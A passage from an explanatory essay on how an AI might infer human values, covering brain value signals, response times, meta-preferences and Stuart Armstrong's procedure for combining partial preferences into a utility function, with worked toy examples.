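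Armstrong (2020) argues in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* that working out what a symbol means is an empirical problem. Suppose a stranger's word "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" seems to mean "fur". If the stranger expects snark whenever there is gavagai, "rabbit" becomes more likely. The more such connections we know, the fewer interpretations fit them all.

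However, a label can predict well without matching anything in the other mind. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone feels fear and disgust together only when they are cold. An observer could treat the combination as a single symbol for "cold" and correctly predict the temperature from it, even though the person has no such symbol. Similarly, a pattern of brain activity that researchers label "value" might predict choices even if the brain does not represent value as such.

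Beliefs and preferences are especially easy to confuse. Suppose a brain has two components that both respond to new information and both influence a third, which selects actions. We cannot tell from the connections alone which of the two contains the beliefs. Requiring preferences to change more slowly than beliefs would help, but this is an assumption about what counts as a preference. Several interpretations can remain possible even when we know the whole program, as with the two-button agent from the start of this subject.

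### Brain activity that tracks value

Neuroscientists have looked for brain activity that rises with how much a person values something. They need people to report that value honestly, so many use an auction devised by the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The person bids for an item, such as a snack, and a computer draws a random price. The person buys the item at that price if it is no higher than their bid, and otherwise buys nothing. Suppose the snack is worth $3 to them. If they bid $5 and the price is $4, they overpay by $1. If they bid $2 and the price is $2.50, they miss a bargain. Bidding $3 avoids both mistakes, so their best bid is what the snack is worth to them.

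*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) combined 24 studies, with 731 participants in total, that used this auction with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Activity rose with people's bids most consistently in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, where 17 of the 24 studies contributed to the result. It also rose in the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward, and in three regions on the right side of the brain.

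People bid inside the scanner in 16 of the studies and outside it in eight. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the bids in both sets of studies, which suggests that the brain may value things even when people aren't being asked for a price. Two of the right-hemisphere regions were more active when people bid inside the scanner, and Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that these regions restrain bidding rather than represent value. They are cautious about the comparison because eight studies is well below the minimum of 17 recommended for this method.

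One of the 24 studies found that activity in the same region also reflects people's confidence in their decisions, and another found that the region becomes involved when people bid on someone else's behalf. High activity could therefore mean a person values the item, feels sure of their choice, or thinks somebody else would like it.

The evidence that such signals cause choices is stronger in animals. Washington University School of Medicine describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between juices. Neurons just above the eyes fire faster for more attractive options, and when the researchers changed these neurons' activity, the monkeys made different choices. But a signal that causes choices could also cause bad ones, so the experiment does not show whether the signal represents the animal's values or the combined effect of its values and biases.

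Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and colleagues (2014), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, tried to predict choices from brain activity recorded when people were not choosing. They modelled how this activity related to people's choices, then used the model to predict choices between new items and choices by new groups of people. They conclude that the predictions were accurate enough to show the approach is feasible. It could be useful where people have never faced a choice, or where their past choices are unreliable.

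Such predictions can be far from certain. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, used patterns of brain activity to predict which of two food packages people would choose, and were right up to 61.2% of the time. If the two packages were equally likely beforehand, a prediction this accurate raises the odds of the predicted choice only to about 1.6 to one (0.612/0.388). One of the two most informative regions was in a part of the brain that processes vision, so the prediction may have depended on how the packages looked rather than on a signal of value. Packaging also influenced the choices themselves, so even if we could predict them perfectly, we would not know whether an attractive package led people to the food they valued more.

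### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the brain processes that make an animal pursue a reward, which he calls "wanting", are partly separate from those that make the reward pleasant, which he calls "liking". Rats, like human babies, make different faces when they taste something sweet and something bitter. After Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the rats would not eat even when food was in front of them, but they still made the normal faces when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of enjoying it.

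If wanting and liking can differ, a single value signal cannot represent both. Newton-Fenner and colleagues associate wanting with decision utility and liking with how an experience feels. They think earlier reviews mixed the two by including studies of pleasant rewards. They also think the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex may be involved in liking, because it did not appear in their main result. But it did appear when they looked for activity common to bidding inside and outside the scanner. The peak of that activity is only two millimetres from the main peak, which they label ventromedial prefrontal. Their separation of wanting from liking may therefore depend partly on how researchers name neighbouring regions of cortex.

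Even if the brain processes could be separated perfectly, a designer would still have to decide which one matters. Suppose someone smokes every day but says they want to quit, and has a strong wanting signal for cigarettes and a weak liking signal. A designer who equates values with wanting would conclude that this person wants to smoke, while one who equates values with liking would conclude that smoking is mostly a mistake. Neither signal represents what the person thinks about being a smoker, which may be the main reason they want to quit.

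### How long a choice takes

Response times are much cheaper to collect than brain scans, and they also give information about the process behind a choice. People usually decide faster when they find one option much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this pattern in *Time Will Tell* to infer preferences when choices are noisy.

Let v be how much better x seems than y to someone choosing between them. v varies between occasions, but its average is u(x) − u(y), the true difference in value. The person picks x when v is positive and y when v is negative, and decides faster the further v is from zero.

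Choices alone show only how often v, the amount by which x seems better than y, is positive. Suppose x seems better by 1 unit on 60% of occasions, and y seems better by 10 units on the other 40%. The average of v is 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so this person values y more although they usually choose x. Someone who assumed the standard form of noisy rationality would wrongly infer that the person values x more. Response times would be a sign of this error, because the person would choose y quickly and x slowly.

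Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that u(x) is at least as large as u(y) if, for every time limit, the person chooses x within that limit at least as often as they choose y within it. The choices of x made within a given time are those where v is above some amount s, and the equally fast choices of y are those where v is below −s. The condition therefore means that, at each s, large advantages for x are at least as common as equally large advantages for y. The average of v is

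u(x) − u(y) = ∫ [P(v > s) − P(v < −s)] ds, for s from 0 to infinity,

and cannot be negative if the bracket never is. In the example, the condition fails for short time limits, so the theorem gives no verdict. It can never favour the option that the person chooses less often, because with no time limit the condition just compares how often they choose each one.

The theorem does not require the noise to have a particular shape, but the noise must average zero. A craving that added 5 units to x every time would look like a preference for x. The theorem assumes that people pick whatever seems better to them, so it does not rule out the sign reversal. People can also act quickly from habit without caring much about the result.

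Researchers have begun to use response times to train AI systems on human preferences. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold, b for one option or −b for the other. If choices count as +1 or −1, then, ignoring the time needed to see the options and press a button,

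average choice / average time = v / b.

With b = 1, raising v from 2 to 4 increases the probability of choosing the better option only from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that would take many choices to detect. The average response time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Response times are therefore most useful for measuring strong preferences, where people choose the same option nearly every time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends this approach to training reward models.

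### Values built from innate drives

Some researchers would start from how brains produce values in general, instead of measuring the value of one item at a time. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay propose that human values come from three sources: emotional systems shared with other mammals, human cognition, and thousands of years of social and cultural history. They draw on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who traced emotions such as fear, care for the young and playfulness to evolutionarily old parts of the mammalian brain. A machine could assume that people have these emotions, then learn how thought and culture have shaped them.

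This makes the sign reversal very unlikely, because a mammal that wanted to be hurt and to lose its young would contradict the starting assumption. But it does not determine most of the differences between people's values, or show that people endorse what they have inherited. For example, rage is one of Panksepp's systems, and many people would like to have less of it.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, gives a more detailed account in *Valence & Normativity*. In his model, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a *valence*, a positive or negative number. The thought "I'm going to get up" stays in mind if its valence is positive, and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed. These numbers ultimately come from innate drives, such as the drive to eat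 when hungry, although experience attaches valence to many other things. In posts from 2025, Byrnes describes two social drives, one that makes it rewarding when other people seem happy and another when they seem to approve of us.

Byrnes thinks that all our desires and values are ultimately built from valence, but he compares it to the atoms in bacteria: understanding them is necessary but doesn't explain everything about bacteria. Valence is also hard to turn into R, because valence belongs to thoughts, while R assigns values to situations and actions. In his example, someone might think of the same trip to the gym as keeping a New Year's resolution or as going somewhere loud, cold and smelly.

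He suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with more weight on whatever the person is paying attention to. Suppose keeping the resolution has a valence of 3 and the unpleasant gym has a valence of −2 (these figures are invented). With 70% of the weight on the resolution, the plan scores 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, and the person goes. With 20%, it scores 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, and they stay at home. Even a designer who could measure both scores perfectly would still have to decide which way of thinking about the gym reveals the person's values.

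Valence can also distort what people think about. Because people tend to drop thoughts with negative valence, someone may avoid thinking about a possible disaster instead of trying to prevent it. A designer who read only the thoughts that came to mind would underestimate how much the person wanted to avoid the disaster.

### Measuring the signal against choices

Researchers say that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represents value because it rises with people's bids. If they thought that people bid most for what they dislike, they could call the same activity a signal of dislike. They rule out this second interpretation by assuming that bids reflect values, and the brain scan provides no evidence for that assumption.

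The signal may also contain the same errors as the choices. In another of the 24 studies that Newton-Fenner and colleagues combined, sleep-deprived men bid more for food and had stronger value signals in the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. The stronger signals could mean that tired people value food more or that tiredness distorts their judgement.

A defender could reply that scientists often calibrate a measure against something less reliable. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with how warm things felt, but now we trust a thermometer over our own sense. In the same way, researchers could calibrate a value signal on simple choices, where people seldom make mistakes, and then use it to check harder ones. If anchoring raised someone's offer for a bottle of wine but left the signal unchanged, that would suggest the offer made without the anchor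 was closer to what the wine is worth to them.

This would be useful evidence, but it requires two further assumptions. The signal must mean the same thing in easy and hard choices, and the error must enter after the signal. The second assumption fails for addiction if, as Bernheim and Rangel believe, drugs distort how the brain predicts rewards. The signal would then rise along with the craving, so it would support the choice even if the choice was a mistake. People also came to trust thermometers because their readings agreed with one another and with a theory of heat, and there is no comparably well-tested theory of how brain signals relate to what people value.

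### Same behaviour, different values

Using internal processes to identify values implies that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still value different things. Functionalists, who hold that mental states depend on what they do rather than what they are made of, disagree among themselves about this. Many define a mental state partly by its relations to other internal states, so they can accept that the two versions of Alice want different things. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead argued that a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. On a view like his, if the two versions of Alice would act alike in every situation, they cannot have different desires just because their algorithms differ.

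Relying on brain processes could have strange consequences. Alice might always choose money over Bob and always say, even to her closest friends, that she wants money, while a process in her brain represents Bob as the better outcome. A helper that trusted the process would overrule everything she said and did. A defender of brain evidence can reply that real people are not like this, and that a difference in what their brains represent would nearly always show up in their behaviour. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about human psychology, and it makes brain evidence mainly a way to tell which familiar kind of person someone is.

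Someone also has to decide which brain processes belong to the person's own values. Armstrong suggests that these are the judgements of better and worse in the mental models people use to think about situations. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a commenter pointed out that someone thinking about another person may also model the other person's judgements, which are not their own values. The finding that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex becomes involved when people bid for others suggests that this could be a difficulty for brain scans. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that current methods cannot identify such models in a brain and will not be able to within ten years, but still thought that looking for them was the most promising approach to learning values.

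Armstrong conceded that reading values directly from the brain is close to science fiction for now. He hoped that defining values in terms of mental models would at least help show when other evidence is unreliable, for example when people are likely to lie about what they want. He was also fairly sure that neuroscience could confirm that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias. The commenter asked how far reflexes should also count as values. Armstrong replied that he does not count reflexes, but does count people's attitudes towards them.

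## Preferences about preferences as an anchor

People have attitudes towards their desires and reflexes. Someone may love gossip and wish they didn't. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, or how to combine them. Meta-preferences might show which of a person's conflicting desires belong in R.

A meta-preference is a preference about what to want, which makes it different from a strong preference or a long-term one. A tired parent who gets up to feed a baby wants to feed it more than they want to sleep, but they need not wish to stop wanting sleep. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement has a preference about money at seventy, not about their own desires. Meta-preferences also differ from moral beliefs. A person may want to lose their taste for expensive wine only to save money, or may believe that envy is wrong without wishing to get rid of their own.

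The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea famous in 1971 with an example of two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the wish to refrain, but he takes the drug anyway. The willing addict has the same craving and is happy with it, and if it began to fade he would try to restore it. Both men take the drug, and their cravings may be equally strong, but only the willing addict wants to act on his.

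This suggests the normative assumption that when a person's preferences conflict, the one they endorse counts as what they value. The unwilling addict's R then favours abstaining and his craving belongs to p, while the willing addict's R favours the drug. The philosopher David Lewis defended a similar view, that to value something is to desire to desire it.

The assumption rules out treating every strong urge as a value. It leaves open the many cases where people have no view about their own preferences, since few have considered whether they want to prefer tea to coffee. It excludes the sign reversal only if we know what the person endorses. Otherwise, we could reverse what they want, which wants they endorse, and how they plan, and they would still behave the same way and endorse what they want.

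### The regress

The assumption is therefore useful only if we can find out people's meta-preferences. There is a simple argument that this brings back the original problem:

1. An observer cannot see a meta-preference directly and has to infer it.
2. The evidence is what the person does, including what they say.
3. All of this belongs to their policy, and many combinations of preferences, meta-preferences and planners produce the same policy.
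4. Choosing between these combinations therefore requires a normative assumption about meta-preferences.
5. If the assumption is that the right meta-preference is the one the person endorses, the observer needs to know their third-level preferences, and the argument starts again.

Suppose an addict enters a clinic and says he hates his craving. Perhaps he does, or perhaps he likes it and wants his family to think he is trying. Both explanations predict that he would enter the clinic and say this. If he adds that he is glad he hates it, both predict that too, so the statement doesn't show which is right. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* makes the same kind of objection to labelled databases of lies, because the labels are also human answers.

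Meta-preferences may still be real and important, but the argument shows that they cannot be the assumption that starts the inference. One could reject the second premise because brains also provide evidence, and Armstrong does look for meta-preferences in people's mental models. But the observer then needs an assumption about which brain processes count.

The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related objection to Frankfurt in 1975. He argued that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what the person really wants. In the terms used here, R could include both a reward for the drug and a reward for being free of the craving, but we would still have to explain why one has authority over the other.

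### Do people know what they endorse?

Using meta-preferences as an anchor still relies on the self-report assumption, even if people have privileged access to their own. An addict may know that he hates his craving without having to observe his own behaviour, but the observer only hears his report. The assumption may be even less safe for meta-preferences than for ordinary preferences, because people often want others to approve of their meta-preferences.

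People do at least distinguish the two levels of preference. In the survey by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues that included the choice between sleep and income, 929 people said both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose. Their two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases, as Ferreira notes in *Which choices merit deference?* (2022).

Other judgments people make about their choices are harder to interpret. Some economists treat low confidence in a choice as a sign that it was a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea in experiments with more than 4,000 people, mostly about gambles. It found that people who expressed low confidence often did not think they could have chosen better. Some were unsure whether the gamble would turn out well, and others found the options about equally good. An observer who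 took low confidence as a sign that people disowned their choices would discard many choices they stood by.

### Does reconsideration converge?

We may not need to trust people's first answers. If they settle on the same view each time they reconsider, that view could be what they endorse. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) tested this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement.

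The students faced the same choices in several forms. For example, they saw a gamble with two stages, and elsewhere the same gamble with the overall odds already calculated. The researchers then showed them pairs of answers that conflicted and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change either answer, both or neither. The researchers also showed them pairs that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers merely because someone asks. When their choices were circular, students could rank the options or decline to. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the procedure.

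Among these 237 students, conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. They resolved a conflict 46.0% of the time but changed matching answers only 1.9% of the time.

Much of this apparent convergence did not last. The average number of circular sets of choices per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, was back at 0.8 when the second began, and then fell to 0.2. Answers in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% after it, partly because most students faced different sums of money the second time. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions. A student can remove a conflict by changing either answer, so consistency is weak evidence that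 they have found the answer they endorse.

The students' explanations are also ambiguous. They attributed 45.7% of their revisions to having made a mistake, and 38.4% to answering the questions having changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think that in the second case the students had come to understand their preferences better. But if the students' own explanation is correct, the procedure changed R, and those revised answers are not evidence of what they valued beforehand.

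Students may also have felt that they ought to be consistent. The matching pairs show that asking students to reconsider was not enough to make them change, but they may still have felt pressure once someone had pointed out a conflict. Hardly any said they had answered to please the experimenters. In a study by Breig and Feldman, people could revise some of their choices without being confronted in this way. An index of consistency, with a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.676 to 0.761, although the limit on which choices they could revise also limited how far it could rise.

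Students did not come to accept every principle. One principle was that a later investment choice should not depend on whether the investor got there by turning down a safe option. (The paper's introduction gives this principle a different name.) Students violated it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Across all the principles, when students left a conflict in place, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

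Reconsideration can therefore separate some conflicts people give up from others they keep. To treat the result as what they value, we must assume that a considered answer has more authority than a first one. Benjamin and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Nielsen and Rehbeck build it into their definition of a mistake as a violation the person would not maintain once they understood it.

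### Inconsistency that people endorse

If people sometimes keep conflicting preferences after reflecting on them, inconsistency alone does not show a mistake. Ferreira separates inconsistencies that people endorse from those they disown. In one of his examples, Norah chooses an apple for the following week but takes a Snickers bar when the time comes. An economist who trusts only deliberate choices would probably conclude that the apple is better for her. Ferreira would ask her later whether she would want herself to make each choice again. If she says yes for the Snickers and no for the apple, he counts the Snickers as better for her by her own judgment.

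The same question can identify a change of mind. Norah used to order pork chops, but now orders a vegetable roast because she has come to care about animal suffering. Her choices are inconsistent, but she stands by the change, so Ferreira would disregard her earlier orders.

People can also disown a choice they make consistently. If Norah smokes every day but says she wants to quit, Ferreira draws no conclusion about whether quitting is better for her, because her choices conflict with what she wants herself to choose. This is more cautious than always counting the preference a person endorses, and the difference would affect many people. Ferreira cites a 2019 report in which 52.7% of smokers in Great Britain said they wanted to quit.

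Ferreira accepts that such reports are fallible and can depend on how someone asks. They may also depend on when someone asks. Norah might endorse her choice of the Snickers while she is hungry and reject it an hour after eating the bar. His method treats her view at the time of the evaluation as authoritative, so whoever picks the time may affect the answer.

### Putting the levels in order

Some meta-preferences apply to themselves. Armstrong gives the examples "I want a simple moral system" and "I want complexity in my values". Both wishes are simple, so a procedure that follows the first by favouring simple preferences will strengthen it, while one that follows the second by favouring complex preferences will weaken it.

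A small invented model shows what can go wrong. Let each wish start with strength 1. The wish for simplicity adds its current strength, s, to every simple preference, including itself, so a stable result would need

s = 1 + s,

which has no solution. Repeating the calculation gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the wish eventually outweighs everything else, although the person never came to care about it more. The wish for complexity subtracts its strength instead, which gives

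s = 1 − s.

This has a solution, s = 1/2, but the repeated calculation never reaches it. At strength 1, the wish cancels itself and falls to 0. At strength 0, it can no longer cancel itself, so it returns to 1 and the cycle repeats.

Armstrong allows a meta-preference to refer only to preferences on levels below its own. Under this rule, a wish for simplicity can strengthen simple first-order preferences but not itself. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the procedure as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, with each level affecting how the procedure treats the next.

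Armstrong's scheme works from the top down, but a meta-preference only raises or lowers the weight of the preferences below it, and a weak one changes them only slightly. The preference a person endorses therefore does not always prevail. Suppose someone loves a particular person very much and also has a vague wish to live up to a formal standard of behaviour. If the wish lowers the weight of that love from 10 to 9, and the competing preference has a weight of 3, the love still prevails. This seems right, but by the same reasoning an addict with a faint wish to be free of an overwhelming craving might count as wanting the drug.

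The ordering prevents loops but does not stop the regress. An observer still has to infer the preferences at the top, and someone has to decide which level each preference belongs to and how to combine those on the highest level. These are further normative assumptions. The person might disagree with them, since some philosophers would want higher levels to count for more than Armstrong allows.

He also leaves some self-referential preferences unresolved. He thinks the purely logical contradictions are probably solvable, but worries more that people tend to reject values because someone else has imposed them. If a machine tells people "this is what you really prefer", they may well reject the answer, whatever it is. A procedure that gave this reaction full weight could never produce an acceptable answer, but ignoring the reaction would override something people care about.

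### Stopping somewhere

Frankfurt's later work offers a reason not to keep appealing to ever higher-order preferences. A person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises for them, or be satisfied with it, meaning they have no interest in changing it. Someone who has decided without reservation to care for an ageing parent need not also ask whether they want to want this.

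This is a plausible answer to Watson, because the series of levels ends with a fact about the person rather than at an arbitrary level. It helps an observer less, because someone who shows no interest in changing a desire may be satisfied with it, resigned to it, or too tired to think about it. The observer needs one assumption to tell these apart and another to justify treating satisfaction as authoritative.

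A designer could stipulate where to stop, as Ferreira does by asking people whether they would want to repeat a choice and asking about no higher level of preference. This ends the regress, because the stipulation is itself a normative assumption. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) argue in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* that the approaches economists have proposed for inconsistent choices all rely on values the economists themselves endorse. On that view, a stipulated level is no worse than the alternatives and has the advantage of being easy to see.

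Bernheim and colleagues ask what evidence could prove that someone who understood their options perfectly, and picked the best one by their own criteria, should have pursued a different objective. A meta-preference against the objective they pursued might look like such evidence, but it counts only if we have already decided that it has authority. This difficulty applies wherever the designer stops.

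### Shame and social pressure

Suppose a man enjoys sentimental love songs, is ashamed of this, and wishes he preferred jazz. His taste harms nobody. If endorsed preferences always override actual ones, a helper should keep the songs away from him and perhaps try to change his taste. Most people would think he would be better off losing the shame.

A defender could say that his shame is not a real meta-preference, because he only fears what his friends would think. We could ask whether he would still want to change if nobody could ever find out. If he says no, he probably has an ordinary preference about his reputation, which he could satisfy by listening on headphones. If he sincerely says yes, Armstrong's weighting would still protect his preference for the songs, provided he loved them enough, whereas Ferreira would draw no conclusion about whether they are good for him. A designer who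 goes further and sides with the songs has to judge that the desire is harmless and that harmless desires need no endorsement, a judgment the man himself does not share.

Social pressure can also produce meta-preferences that people hold without any sense of conflict. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming might want a career, wish she didn't, and be satisfied with that wish. Reconsidering might make her more consistent by leading her to give up the career rather than the wish. Discounting the wish because of where it came from would also count against valuing honesty and wanting to be less selfish, which most of us learned from other people too. To reject her wish but keep these, a designer needs a test that separates them. One option is to ask whether she would keep the wish if she fully understood its origins, but this replaces her actual preferences with hypothetical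 ones.

A commenter on *A theory of human values* objected to Armstrong's scheme because it uses each person's meta-preferences to determine their final values. The commenter would have worried less if the person were someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, but most people have spent far less time examining what they want to want. The commenter also feared that such a scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to answer philosophical questions well. If a machine fixed the woman's values while she still wished she were less ambitious, she might never have the chance to change her mind.

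## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

Armstrong's way of ordering meta-preferences is one step in a larger procedure from his 2019 research agenda. The procedure aims to produce a single *utility function* for one person at roughly one moment. This function gives every possible world a number for how good it is by that person's standards. It serves as R, but it scores whole worlds, including their history and the person's own state. Armstrong thought there was at least a 10% chance that this approach could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

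In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong divides the work into finding a person's partial preferences in their mental models and combining them. He considers the first task more important because it determines what the partial preferences are, although people tend to have strong opinions about the second.

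### From mental models to one function

A *partial preference* is a comparison that a person makes, in their own mental model, between two situations that differ in one respect, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, or thinking that something would be much worse with witnesses around. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption: "the universe does not compel us to do so". If an observer reads the comparisons correctly, which requires symbol grounding, the assumption rules out the sign reversal, because someone who avoids a dark alley, for example, pictures being mugged as the worse outcome. The assumption does not cover cases where comparisons conflict or where the person has never made one.

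People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so an observer has to ask for most of them, and asking can create new preferences. Armstrong therefore uses *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that depart only slightly from people's present situation. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long description of life there might sway the answer. He also restricts wishes such as "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X", because they would allow long descriptions again.

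A commenter doubted that the mental models exist before the question is asked. If asked about tea and coffee, the commenter would make up a model on the spot, perhaps of a large coffee and a small tea, and the wording of the question would influence which model they made up. Armstrong replied that more general preferences about taste and pleasure, and about how to handle future choices, might settle the matter. This is plausible for drinks, but the order of survey questions can change people's answers about abortion even though they have general views about it.

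Each comparison has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong reduces the weight of comparisons about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, because the concepts people use may break down there. The person may feel completely certain about such a case, so the reduction is the designer's decision. The procedure also corrects false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected, the procedure records the wish to be happy and respected. If dating that person would bring neither, an AI using the resulting utility function would steer them away from it.

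Next, the procedure groups similar comparisons and extends each group to all possible worlds. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence and theft anywhere. The procedure puts these extended preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises, so an altruist with murderous tendencies might do charity work and play aggressive online games. Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Finally, the designers check the result for disasters, using standards that are hard to express as comparisons, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is terrible.

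### An illustration with three preferences

Suppose someone is choosing between a flat in the city, where they would see their friends four times a month, and a house in a village, where they would see them twice. Short questions have produced three partial preferences, one of which compares four visits a month with one. Nobody asked about two visits, so the procedure has to assume a value for them. If it treats each extra visit as equally valuable, the value of two visits is a third of the way from the value of one to the value of four. If it treats each doubling as equally valuable, the value of two visits is halfway between them.

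| Partial preference | Weight | City | Village, equal value per visit | Village, equal value per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four visits a month rather than one | 5 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Quiet nights rather than noisy ones | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A garden rather than none | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.50 |

Both scales are consistent with everything the person said, but the city wins on one and the village on the other. A meta-preference can reverse the result again. Suppose the person wishes they cared more about other people, and this wish adds 1.5 to the weight on friendship. On the doubling scale, the city now scores 6.5 and the village 3 + 6.5/2 = 6.25.

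### A robot with mixed preferences

Armstrong worked through a longer example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, a post from October 2019. An imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. It prefers a cube in the red bin to one in the blue bin with weight 20, the red bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the blue bin with weight 12. These weights don't fit together, because the two smaller steps add up to 24. Armstrong therefore chooses the utility function U that makes the total of

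w × (w − [U(better) − U(worse)])²

as small as possible, where w is the weight of each comparison. The weight appears twice because he takes it to measure both how much better one outcome is and how much the person cares about getting the order right. For cubes, the formula gives 10.46 for the red bin, 0 for the floor and −10.46 for the blue bin. The robot feels less strongly about eggs, with every weight lower by 3, and the corresponding figure for the correct bin is 8.60.

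The robot dislikes seeing any object move along the belt towards the exit, with weight 1 per step, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg on the floor. The formula therefore does not determine how the two sets of outcomes compare, and Armstrong's rule gives them the same average value. As a result, an egg in some positions on the belt is worth up to +2, although the robot has never favoured having eggs there.

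The robot also has meta-preferences to treat cubes and eggs symmetrically (weight 1) and to consider only preferences about bins (weight 2). Each can change the weights of the preferences below it by at most its own weight. The bins-only preference removes the belt preferences, because their weights are 2 and 1. The symmetry preference lowers the cube weights by 1 and raises the egg weights by 1, which changes 10.46 and 8.60 to about 9.84 and 9.22.

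The example shows that the steps can together produce a definite answer. But Armstrong chose the robot's preferences and assumed that an observer could read them, so the example does not test the part of the project he considers most important.

### How much the free choices matter

Armstrong wants the utility function to be adequate rather than elegant. He hopes that the many free choices in the procedure will not matter much, because every reasonable version should avoid disasters. The sum includes a strong preference against killing everyone, which shifts the result away from that outcome. He also argues that even a rough approximation would help. If an AI considered ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful, both we and a very intelligent AI could see that most people would hate the result.

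A commenter objected that the AI's intelligence cannot show that the procedure is sound. Armstrong explained that he meant only that if the ideal version of the procedure captures what people care about, an AI approximating it should still avoid outcomes that are obviously bad by the ideal version's standard. He left the question of whether the ideal version does capture this to the rest of the agenda and further research.

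The choice between city and village partly supports his claim. Where the person would live depended on the scale, but both homes give them much of what they want. A noisy flat with no garden and one visit a month scores 0 on both scales, so neither ranks it above the other two homes.

The scales differ more in situations further from ordinary life. For two visits a month, they differed by less than a point. Now suppose an AI could arrange for friends to visit 30 times a month. Extending the equal-value-per-visit scale gives this a score of 5 × 29/3 ≈ 48, while the doubling scale gives about 12. A designer who assumed that nobody wants more than four visits would give it 5. These large differences are a good reason for Armstrong's discount on extreme cases. But a powerful AI could bring about many such cases, and in them the choice of scale might matter more than anything the person said.

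Armstrong found that a free choice could also affect ordinary rankings. In *Toy model piece #5*, he considers someone who ranks A above B and C, and B above C, D and E, with each comparison given weight 1. His earlier method gave half a point to the better outcome in each pair and took half a point from the worse one. A and B then tie at 1, even though the only direct comparison between them favours A. If the person also ranks B above another outcome, F, B overtakes A because it appears in more comparisons. The squared-error formula keeps A above B by 2/3, with or without the comparison between B and F.

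Two methods that both seemed reasonable ranked the same outcomes differently. Armstrong noticed the problem because the example had only a handful of outcomes and the right order was obvious. With millions of comparisons, a similar fault might be much harder to see. The rule that caused trouble with the belt, that unconnected groups of outcomes should have the same average value, is another free choice. When a commenter on *Toy model piece #5* asked for the reason behind it, Armstrong answered that there was no information to distinguish the groups. But other rules would be just as compatible with that lack of information.

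The choice of common scale can also give one preference far more influence than another. *Toy model piece #2* considers scaling every preference so that its average over all worlds is 0 and its maximum is 1. Suppose there are 101 possible worlds, and one preference favours a single world while another opposes a single world. After scaling, the favoured world is 1.01 points above the rest, but the opposed one is 101 points below. If they are the same world, the opposing preference wins, whereas scaling both preferences from 0 to 1 would produce a tie. Armstrong thinks this imbalance is acceptable, even desirable, because opposing one world leaves 100 others available. The scaling would help exclude a catastrophe, but it would also give a petty aversion the same weight.

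Some disasters may not appear in anybody's partial preferences. Armstrong mentions philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which people hand over one mental task after another to machines until nothing of themselves is left. Each step could satisfy the preferences the procedure had recorded. Armstrong accepts that preferences about identity may not prevent this outcome, and that it may need separate treatment. His claim is therefore most convincing for disasters that people already fear.

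### Extending a preference to new cases

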